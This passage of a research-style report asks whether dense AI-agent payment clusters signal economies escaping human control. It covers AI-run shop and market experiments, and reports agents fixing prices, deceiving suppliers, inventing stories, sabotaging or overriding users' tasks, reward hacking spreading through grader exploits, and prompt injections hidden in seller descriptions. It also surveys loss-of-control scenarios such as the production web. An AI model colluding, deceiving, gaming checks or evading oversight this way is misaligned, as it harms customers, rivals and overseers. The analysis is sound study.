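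Tax authorities have dealt with similar clusters for years. Under a value-added tax, a firm can usually subtract the tax on its purchases from the tax on its sales. Suppose three shell companies sell the same non-existent steel in a circle for $1 million each time. The records show $3 million of trade, but each company's purchases equal its sales, so none owes any tax.

*Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading in Goods and Services Tax* (2022) describes how dealers in India use fake sales of this kind to hide real sales on which they evaded tax. An x402 operator would instead want people to notice the traffic, but in both cases the result is a dense cluster with little or no real trade inside it.

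Mathews, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *An algorithmic approach to handle circular trading in commercial taxing system*, treated traders as points and sales as arrows and wrote algorithms to detect circular trading. They tested them on tax records from the Indian state of Telangana that included a known case. A tax authority has an advantage over an analyst of x402 because its records name the businesses on both sides of a sale, and it can demand to inspect the goods. Ordinary research on invoices also needs some cleaning of this kind. Astuti and Piras removed invoices that Italian firms had issued to themselves, because these do not represent trade.

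Value closure can help separate the three explanations. In an efficiently automated supply chain, money comes in from households and goes out to workers and owners, so the chain should not be closed. A decoupled group or an operator paying itself could be closed. To tell those two apart, an investigator would have to find out who owns the accounts and whether the payments bought anything. If 300 accounts belong to one company and the server behind them does nothing, the explanation is self-payment, but decoupling becomes a serious possibility if they belong to 300 companies that supply each other with data and computing.

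If agents pay only each other on one ledger, that does not prove they are cut off from the rest of the economy. An airline's purchasing, pricing and maintenance agents might pay each other over x402 for real work, while passengers buy tickets by card and staff receive wages by bank transfer. The ledger would show only the payments between agents, even though all the airline's revenue came from passengers.

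A shared funder can also be misleading. Suppose an investor starts 300 AI-run companies and sends each $50 from an account used for nothing else, and the companies trade only with each other. The study's rules would probably treat them as one operator's wallets and class their trade as internal or fictitious, even though the investor might have no idea what the companies were buying or why. On the ledger, that trade would look almost the same as lnpay's 337 wallets paying its hub.

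## Shops and test markets run by AI

Since 2025, several groups have run experiments in which AI agents manage shops or trade in artificial markets. The researchers know what they told the agents to do and can read every message, whereas an analyst of x402 payments has to guess who owns the accounts and what the payments were for. The agents sometimes fixed prices, deceived suppliers or got poor deals for the people they represented, but the automated-counterparty share did not predict when this happened. A shop with only human customers had serious problems, while a market with an agent on both sides of every deal worked fairly well.

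### Shops with human customers

In 2025, Anthropic put its AI model, Claude, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shopkeeper, called Claudius, lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The second phase used newer versions of Claude, better tools and two AI colleagues, Seymour Cash, who acted as chief executive, and Clothius, who designed T-shirts and other merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

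All the customers were people, so the automated share of sales was zero. A person also approved every purchase of stock, so the shop's suppliers would not have counted it as an automated customer either. The AI managers still made many decisions that hurt the business. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, was supposed to stop Claudius from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of these problems.

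Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer offered to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. If two AI-run firms used the same model, both might miss an error like this.

Andon Labs, which built the shop with Anthropic, has also run AI vending machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines with more than 500 human users and over $14,000 in sales. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one machine into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

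In 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent a lease, a budget and full authority over a Stockholm café (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). It also opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with human staff and an AI manager, which fired an employee in August (Barmann, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow*, 2026). Both are AI-run firms, but their customers are mostly people who walk in.

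The nearest thing to a group of real AI-run firms is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest that began on November 30, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each ran five businesses without human help, and that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. All 15 lost money. One that sold same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

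OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won the contest with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. It spent an average of $65 on advertising, about 73% of its spending. Online platforms usually sell advertising by automatic auction, so most of that money probably went to automated counterparties. The platforms are ordinary companies, however, so this was not trade between AI-run firms. The contest also banned cold outreach, which would have made it harder for the 15 businesses to sell to each other. There seems to be no documented case of a real AI-run firm regularly buying from another.

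### Agents that trade for people

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude trade their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent with a $100 budget then bargained on each person's behalf, and nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

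Every deal had agents on both sides, so the automated-counterparty share was 100% for every trader. People were broadly satisfied. They rated the deals at about 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents made some odd mistakes. One bought a snowboard identical to one its user already owned, and another made up a story about moving house while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog.

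Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

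The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Among the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Counting automated deals would not have revealed the disadvantage either, because AI agents made all the deals in both groups.

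Microsoft researchers and colleagues looked at a larger market with no real people in it. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. A customer might want a particular meal at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P.

V is twice the average price of the items, F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price paid. If a meal costs $20 on average, V is $40. A suitable restaurant that charges $16 scores 24, and one that charges $24 scores 16. A restaurant that charges $16 but lacks the required outdoor seating scores −16.

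When the agents received a list of the three best matches, two of the models came close to the highest possible total score for customers. With ordinary search, raising the number of results from three to 100 cut that score by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time. Some sellers hid false instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always ignored these instructions, but weaker models often sent every payment to the manipulative seller.

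Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, since the agents had no aims that conflicted with the customers'. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A preference for first offers could lead AI agents to trade mostly with each other, even without drift from human direction or any gain in efficiency. AI-run sellers can answer within seconds, so agents that take the first offer would buy mostly from them, even if a slower, human-run restaurant had a better price.

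### Price-fixing between rivals

Vending-Bench, another Andon Labs test, gives an AI model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Software simulates all the suppliers and shoppers, so every transaction is automated on both sides.

The models in the July 2026 contest could email each other. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Suppose 300 shoppers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. Sol would earn $65 a day by keeping the agreement (65 cents on each of 100 bottles) and $192 by breaking it (64 cents on each of 300).

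Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that figure as the model's score when it ran a machine without rivals. The figure is therefore not evidence about whether price-fixing was profitable.

Models colluded in some contests but not in others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price-fixing in an earlier contest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that another contest had no collusion, but that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments.

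Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a simpler test, a game in which three to eight agents sold the same product and paid the same wholesale price. In theory, such sellers should keep undercutting each other until almost no profit remains. The agents instead agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and copied each other's prices from a public list when they didn't.

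A count of trades would miss most of this collusion, because rivals can fix prices without buying anything from each other. Three machines that sell only to passers-by don't trade with each other, whether they compete or collude. The main exception is Fable 5's plan to sell stock wholesale to a rival. If the plan had worked, Fable 5 would have used trade between the two AI-run firms to control the rival's prices.

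Most of this behaviour is also weak evidence of drift, because the models' task was to make as much money as possible, and fixing prices or cheating suppliers can help with that. Programs can harm outsiders while doing what their owners asked, as in the Flash Crash.

Anthropic found a clearer departure from instructions in a test that involved no trade. It told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Many sabotaged each other's work. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers then gave up the task their users had set. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents' agreement still overrode what people had asked for.

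### Whether the share predicted trouble

| Case | Automated share | Who lost out |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | 0% of sales | The shop, through refunds and giveaways |
| Project Deal | 100% | People with weaker agents |
| Magentic Marketplace | 100% | Customers whose agents chose badly |
| Vending-Bench Arena, July 2026 | 100% | Rivals who kept to the agreed prices |
| Vending-Bench Arena, September 2026 | 100% | Suppliers |

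A high share of trade with AI-run counterparties was neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble in these cases. But the cases are a poor test of whether a high share makes trouble more likely, because the share is always 0% or 100% and the models, tasks and instructions also differ.

A better experiment would vary only the share of traders represented by agents. For example, researchers could repeat Project Deal with agents bargaining for none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the traders, while the rest bargained for themselves. If agents departed from their instructions more often as the share rose, the share would be somewhat useful as a warning. Bansal and colleagues note that their software could be extended to markets that mix people and agents, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

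### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Links between AI agents can matter even when no money passes along them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automatic check. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test. Suppose a program has to add up parcel weights, but the test expects 4 + 6 to equal 11. An honest agent submits correct code that fails the test, or reports the fault. A cheating agent breaks its instructions by adding a line that returns 11 in that one case.

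For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% by then where they posted warnings.

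The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the neighbours' influence, because some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would raise cheating by both an agent and its neighbours. Experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw are stronger evidence. Adding one teammate's accepted cheat to the shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96% with one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% with another. Group size mattered much less. When the record was empty, only two of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated.

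Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The networks used a single OpenAI model, and none of their 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. But in a separate experiment within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

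Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a similar case at Google DeepMind. A group of 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 open problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents influence each other or similar agents independently come to behave the same way. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem about agents that shared exploits on a message board. These agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

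If cheating does spread, the number of links matters. Suppose 5% of agents cheat and each agent sees the work of six others chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one cheat is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%.

With 20 neighbours, it is 64%. At Vaid's rates of 44% and 2%, about 13% of agents would cheat in the next round with six neighbours, and 29% with 20. These estimates are rough, because one cheat among 20 examples may have less influence than one among six.

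A densely connected group of AI-run firms could spread bad behaviour even if all its money came from households and all its profits went to human owners. Measuring value closure would not detect this risk. Tight clustering might even limit the spread. Vaid compared networks in which an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours with networks whose links were random. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, though the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

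### Why a link in these tests is not a trade

In Vaid's networks, a link lets one agent read another's work, but a trade usually reveals much less. A bakery that buys flour sees the price, the delivery and the invoice, but not the mill's software or how the mill passed its safety inspection. If the mill cheated, the bakery would have to learn of it some other way before it could copy the cheating.

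Two rival mills that never trade might share a code library or hire agents from the same supplier, so a trick could pass between them without any payment. To estimate the risk of spread, an investigator would need to know which firms can see each other's work. Knowing which firms pay each other would be a poor substitute, although trading partners do learn some things about each other through contracts and negotiations.

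Firms can also behave alike without any link between them. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently gave a piece of work the same name. If several AI-run firms in a trading cluster began to cheat in the same way, the cause might be their shared model.

### Markets closed on purpose

A cluster may also be closed because people designed it that way. *Virtual Agent Economies*, the source of the term permeability, sorts markets of AI agents by how permeable they are and by whether they were designed or emerged on their own. It predicts that the current path will lead to a large, accidental and highly permeable market, in which a crash among agents could spread to the human economy. It discusses deliberately insulated markets as an alternative.

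One proposal is a separate currency for agents. Agents could trade quickly among themselves, while people supervised the exchange of that currency for ordinary money. Permeability is hard to control, however, because it depends on what many organizations do. If 50 firms kept their agents inside an insulated market but one also let its agents trade outside with the same funds, a failure could spread through that firm.

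*Virtual Agent Economies* also suggests giving every user the same amount of the currency, so that people with less money or weaker agents could compete more fairly. It acknowledges that more capable agents might still bid more effectively. In Project Deal, every agent started with $100 and people with the stronger model still got better prices, which suggests that equal budgets may not be enough.

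*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further by proposing to separate the agents' market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check their outputs before these affected the real world. This would be one of four layers of protection, along with safeguards for each agent, monitoring and regulation.

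Suppose AI agents for 40 haulage companies trade delivery slots for tokens, making 10,000 trades a day. A person reviews their 50 daily requests to exchange tokens for dollars or change a real lorry's route. People chose the market's boundary, can refuse any request and can shut the market down. The usual measures would still make it look decoupled, because nearly all its transactions are between machines and almost no value leaves the group.

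Insulation also makes supervision easier, because one person might review 50 requests a day, while nobody could review 10,000 trades. But the reviewer sees only the results, so if the agents had agreed among themselves to raise the price of slots, each of the 50 requests might still look normal.

Because permeability covers influence in both directions, low permeability could mean that people have contained the agents or that the agents no longer respond to people. To tell which, an investigator could check who set the boundary, how often reviewers refuse a request and whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. The investigator could also plant errors, as suggested earlier for purchasing managers, to see whether the reviewers are paying attention.

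A dense group of agents might be a warning sign even inside a deliberately closed market. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for stable, closely connected groups, because agents working together could develop abilities that none of them has alone. They would also track the hardest tasks such groups can complete, which a record of the links between agents would not show.

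## Imagined economies of AI-run firms, and the replies

No one seems to have documented AI-run firms trading regularly with each other, so the strongest arguments for the decoupling reading come from imagined economies. In some, AI-run firms eventually need no one but each other. In others, each firm keeps its owners content while the group escapes control.

### A steel company and a mining-robot company

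*Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve people's lives, its workers have families to support, and parents buy the cars. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. Each change raises profits. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. This economy could keep building mines, roads and factories, and its statistics would show growth, even if no person wanted any of it.

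Alexander reduces the idea to two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each will sell for money, but will also accept the other's product if it is cheap enough. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and digs up enough ore for 30 tonnes before it wears out. Each robot then provides the steel for three more, so one robot becomes 59,049 after ten generations.

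Alexander doubts that this would happen. The first companies must have sold to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company exists to meet some human demand, however indirectly. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop, so one could form only by accident. Alexander's example is a pair of pricing programs that pushed a book about fly genetics above $20 million. If one program always charges 30% more than its rival and the rival always charges 1% less than the first, a $20 book reaches $20 million after about 55 rounds. But prices can rise this way without a single sale. A loop of trade is much harder to start by accident because it has to keep obtaining ore and energy.

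This argument's weakness is that it explains why people found companies but not whom those companies later serve. A steel company that began by supplying carmakers could replace those customers with robot makers one contract at a time. A loop would then form without anyone having planned it, even though no step looked like an accident.

### Whether the owners of the ore can refuse

The economist Robert Murphy replied within a month in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for the free-market think tank FEE. Two of his objections, which he calls quibbles, are that no physical process can turn robots into steel and back forever without loss, and that the two companies would earn no return if a robot and a unit of steel always had the same value. These objections apply to a loop that stays the same size, but in the example above, each robot leads to three more, so the loop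 earns a return as long as it can get ore.

Murphy's main objection is that if people own the mines, the robots can't multiply unless those people agree to sell the ore. If the robots moved on to asteroids, governments could assign property rights there too. Murphy compares an uncontrolled loop to cattle overgrazing public land because nobody owns the grass. Where property rights are clear, machines can control only what they have earned by supplying the original human owners.

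A reader of Murphy's blog post about the article, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), asked what would stop very productive machines from earning enough to buy all the land and raw materials. Murphy drew a comparison to American slavery. He argued that in 1855, enslaved people could not have developed a large separate economy unless slaveholders chose to free them. Similarly, someone who programs robots to explore the solar system and stop taking orders has made a choice, and Murphy did not think humanity needed to worry about it.

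This answer shows that each step needs someone's consent, but not that anyone consents to the result. Suppose people sell AI-run firms 2% of their remaining ore-bearing land every year. People would own 36% of the original land after 50 years and 13% after 100, even though every seller was happy with the price. One owner's refusal does little. If nine of ten mine owners refuse to sell, the tenth can charge more. Refusal slows the sales when a few people own most of the ore or many owners act together, and only if they haven't already handed the decision to sell to software.

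Murphy also makes a more general argument from the theory of value. Land that can grow wine grapes is expensive because people will pay for wine. Every firm, whoever or whatever runs it, must profit by selling something customers value, which ties it to their judgments. But Murphy deliberately writes "customers" rather than "consumers", because charities and religious groups also buy things. That choice weakens the reply, since the mining-robot company is a customer of the steel company. The need for profit ties a firm to human judgments only if the money at the end of the chain of purchases belongs to people.

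Alexander imagines a rich philanthropist setting up an automated charity that pays for mathematical research forever. If the charity held 0.1% of the money in the economy, it would have about 0.1% of the influence, and the rest of the economy would still serve people. On this view, the danger depends on how much money machines hold on their own account.

### Errors that build up, and owners without votes

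Alexander also suggests that control could weaken gradually along a supply chain. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it serves, and each layer slightly misreads what the next one wants, the mine could end up doing something quite different from what those people want. Suppose each layer preserves a fraction s of what the next one wants and the losses compound. After n layers, the fraction left is sⁿ. With 100 layers, that is 90% if s is 0.999, 37% if s is 0.99 and 0.6% if s is 0.95.

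Multiplying the losses is probably too pessimistic, because buyers correct their suppliers. A bakery that receives bad flour will complain or change mills, whatever the mill's software was optimizing for. Errors should accumulate mainly where the next buyer can't detect them or has no reason to mind, as when a mill pollutes a river but sells excellent flour.

Alexander supposes that people would at least remain the final shareholders, since someone had to invest in the first company, but asks readers whether this is right. It is right about profits under fairly weak conditions, but not about votes. Suppose two AI-run firms each own 90% of the other, and people own the remaining 10% of both. When one firm pays a dividend, people receive 10% and the other firm receives 90%. If the other firm pays that out too, people get 10% of it, and so on. Their total is

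0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,

so every dollar eventually reaches people. But they have only 10% of the votes at each firm, and the other firm's management casts the rest. People would own all the profits without being able to replace a single director, and they would receive those profits only if the two managements chose to pay dividends. Company law in many countries restricts voting with shares held in this way, although a longer ring of firms with smaller holdings might avoid the restrictions.

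### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes how competition could lead to a loss of control, even without an accidental loop or an automated owner. Companies adopt software that first advises managers and then does their jobs, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form what Critch calls the production web, which can soon operate without outside supplies.

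At first, people do well. Goods become very cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawyers struggle to show any harm, because competition law defines harm as harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web of companies too much to shut it down. It eventually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

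Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, but the result is the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead and the others keep going if one person wanders off. In the production web, a company that slows down to consult its owners loses business to a competitor. Critch therefore argues that fixing or closing individual companies might not be enough, and that reducing the competitive pressure could be just as important.

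Two of the versions differ in how easily a firm's automated-counterparty share could be measured. In one, the companies abandon banks for purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. An outsider would then have little hope of calculating any firm's share, unless the payments appeared on an open ledger with named accounts. In the other, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. The regulators could probably calculate the share for every firm, but governments would be under heavy pressure not to act on it, because countries with looser rules grow faster, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

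### Why a loyal company would stop consulting its owners

In comments on the post, critics asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would maximize production. They argued that such a company, like one that maximized production, would automate, trade with other automated companies and reinvest heavily, but would still pay its owners when they wanted the money. They added that a loyal AI chief executive who foresaw the danger would warn the board.

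One critic also argued that looking after people would cost too little to matter in competition. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, that investor's has grown about 6,900-fold. The investor's share of the economy has fallen by 31%, a small loss over that much growth.

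Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that boards would give it up in small steps. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the owners want. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but it complies. Every board would prefer that all boards keep the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch points to competition law as one obstacle.

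The table gives an invented example with two companies. Each figure is the first company's value to its owners, in millions of dollars, minus the cost of decisions they dislike.

| | The rival keeps its meetings | The rival drops its meetings |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its meetings | 10 | 4 |
| The company drops its meetings | 14 | 7 |

The company does better by dropping its meetings, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop them and end up with 7 each instead of 10.

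The critics objected that a program that keeps the board happy while moving away from what the board really wants is simply misaligned, so the remedy is to build better systems. One added that a few powerful governments, such as those of the United States and China, could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers, if those governments had them, would warn them in time. Critch still gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually lose control in this way this century until humanity died out.

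Much of this disagreement depends on how much the meetings reduce the company's value. If a monthly afternoon with the board is enough to keep the program on course, dropping it might raise the company's value from 10 to only 10.1, and few boards would take the risk. If the program makes a million decisions a month and needs a week to explain the important ones, the board would be much more tempted to drop the meetings. A later reader of the post also doubted that companies would change as quickly as Critch assumes, since inefficient large firms can survive for years and customers may object to automation. Both factors would slow the change, but the incentives in the table would stay the same.

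### What happens when firms no longer need workers

Critch's boards start with control and delegate it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy serves people because it depends on them as workers and buyers. In the paper's example, people can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour.

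People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, for example through strikes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without intending it is more important. A company that needs 5,000 workers has to offer wages and conditions they will accept, even if none of them ever goes on strike. If AI does the work, the company loses this reason to please people, and the former workers have less to spend on what other companies make.

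The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose real household spending doubles from $70 to $140 while the economy grows from $100 to $1,400. Households' share of spending then falls from 70% to 10%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get basic necessities, perhaps because AI-run firms can pay more for land and energy.

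An obvious reply is that people don't need wages to be buyers, because they can live on dividends or state payments and their purchases will count as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable, but they argue that state payments would create a political problem. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often the case with governments that have large oil revenues. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

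Labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through the spread of electricity, assembly lines and computers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it could replace human thinking in nearly every task, which would leave displaced workers with no other work to move into. If they are right, labour's share should eventually fall a long way. A rise in trade between automated firms would be much weaker evidence for their view, because it could happen while labour's share stayed at 60%.

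Their proposed measures include AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. The last is closely related to the automated-counterparty share, because a firm's sales to unsupervised AI buyers are part of that spending. But a total for AI spending doesn't show who received the money. $1 billion of unsupervised spending could all have gone to human-run farms, or all to other AI-run firms.

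### Why cheaper deals mean more trade between machines

The efficient-automation reading also predicts a large increase in trade between machines, because AI agents could lower the cost of using markets. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such costs, called transaction costs, help to explain why firms exist. A company that buys something has to find a supplier, negotiate, write a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it. If that costs too much, the company does the work itself. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents could do all of these purchasing tasks very cheaply, which would change what firms make and what they buy.

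Suppose a lamp maker needs two million cardboard inserts a year and makes them for $1.00 each. A supplier would charge 85 cents, but finding suppliers, bargaining and checking quality would add 30 cents per insert, so buying would cost $1.15. If AI agents cut those added costs to 5 cents, buying would cost 90 cents and the lamp maker would switch. If both companies used agents, this would create $1.7 million a year in new trade between machines. The lamps, the company's owners and its customers could all stay the same.

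Agents could also make deals that nobody would have bothered with before. They can ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once or start bargaining over a holiday rental more than a year ahead. The number of transactions may therefore grow faster than their value.

AI will probably increase trade between firms, but it may not, because it can also make it cheaper to manage work inside a company. If the lamp maker's own cost fell from $1.00 to 80 cents, it would keep making the inserts. If this happened often, AI could make far more of the economy's decisions while trade between firms shrank, and an analyst who watched only trade would miss the change.

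The transaction-cost argument is reassuring because someone wants the agent for what it can obtain. But Shahidi and colleagues say that companies as well as consumers may use agents in markets. When an AI-run firm uses one, the demand comes from that firm, and one has to look further along the chain of trade to find a person. Their analysis also leaves out superintelligent AI, so it has little bearing on the last stages of Critch's story.

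They also don't claim that cheaper deals always make people better off. Each job applicant gains by having an agent write tailored applications, but when everyone does this, employers can't find the good candidates among thousands of letters. The boards that all drop their meetings face the same kind of problem. But Shahidi and colleagues expect better market design to help, for example by charging a small fee for each application, while Critch worries that no one will be able to impose such rules in time.

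### How much firms already sell to other firms

Many firms today sell only to other firms. National statisticians call the goods and services that firms use up in production "intermediate inputs". The flour a bakery buys is an intermediate input, while the bread a family buys is a final purchase. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Output by Industry* (2025) explains that gross output counts both kinds of sale, while GDP leaves out the intermediate ones.

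In the second quarter of 2026, US private industries had a gross output of $50.05 trillion at an annual rate, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026). Their intermediate inputs were $21.00 trillion, according to its *Intermediate Inputs by Industry* (2026). Intermediate inputs were therefore about 42% of gross output, almost the same as a year earlier.

This figure only approximates how much US firms sell to each other. The St. Louis Fed notes that intermediate inputs include foreign goods and services, so some of the money goes to suppliers abroad. The figure also leaves out machinery and buildings, which count as investment and would raise the share of business that firms do with other firms.

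Even so, 42% is a useful benchmark. If every American firm let software do all its routine buying while households still made their own choices, roughly two-fifths of private sales by value would have an automated buyer, or more if machinery were included. A national share of 30% or 40% would therefore be weak evidence of decoupling, and a steel mill could reach 100% simply because households don't buy steel beams.

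A rise in the intermediate share itself would not prove drift from human direction either. Suppose an economy has $100 of gross output and $40 of intermediate inputs, and its firms then turn their accounting departments into separate companies that charge them $10. Gross output becomes $110 and intermediate inputs become $50, so the share rises from 40% to 45%. GDP is still $60, and the same people are doing the same accounts. The cheaper deals that Shahidi and colleagues expect could raise the share in the same way.

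Official statistics could also make Alexander's loop look healthier than it is. The steel would count as an intermediate input, but the mining robots would count as investment, which is part of GDP. GDP would grow as the robots multiplied, even if no household bought anything from either company. To notice the problem, an economist would have to separate household purchases from investment.

### Who owns the firms

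The two readings differ on whether the people who own AI-run firms on paper can still sell them, replace their directors or change their instructions. An outsider can find part of the answer in company registers and, for listed firms, in published accounts and the results of shareholder votes. The outsider could use these records to identify a ring of firms that own each other, and then calculate how many of the votes people actually hold.

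Researchers could also check whether owners ever overrule management. If shareholders of 50 AI-run firms voted for 20 changes against management's advice over five years, and the firms made 18 of them, the owners would seem to have real power. If no such votes took place, the owners might be satisfied, or they might not understand the firms well enough to object. Privately held firms publish much less, so an outsider might learn only the owners' names.

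A high share price wouldn't show that a company was serving its shareholders well. A shareholder who lives beside the company's factory could gain $500 from the shares and lose $2,000 through illness caused by the factory's pollution.

### Who can stop them

Murphy's argument depends on owners of raw materials refusing to sell, and that of Critch's critics depends on governments intervening. Critch doubts that anyone could still intervene once the web of AI-run firms was large enough. Alexander gives a smaller example, a ride-hailing program with no company behind it that pays strangers in Bitcoin to keep it running. A government could arrest the programmer, but the service would continue as long as drivers and passengers used it.

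Outsiders can't observe a power that nobody uses, but court orders, product bans and suppliers' refusals provide natural tests of it. The effect on the whole group matters, not just the effect on the firm that received the order. Suppose a regulator tells five AI-run mills to stop using an additive. Four of them (80%) obey within a month, but their customers move to mills abroad, and total use of the additive falls by only 5%. In that case, the regulator can stop individual mills but has little effect on the trade.

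An observer should also ask how hard it would be to shut the AI-run firms down. A city could close a group of them that supplied 3% of its food and buy elsewhere, but if the group supplied 80%, the legal power to close it might be of little use. Local sales figures could show this dependence growing years before anyone tried to use that power.

### Who finally buys

On the efficient-automation reading, households are still the final buyers. Household spending figures are public, and statistical agencies publish tables of what each industry buys from the others, but these tables group firms by product and don't record which ones are AI-run. The next section traces payments through two worked examples of economies, then discusses a formal model by Ely and Szentes.

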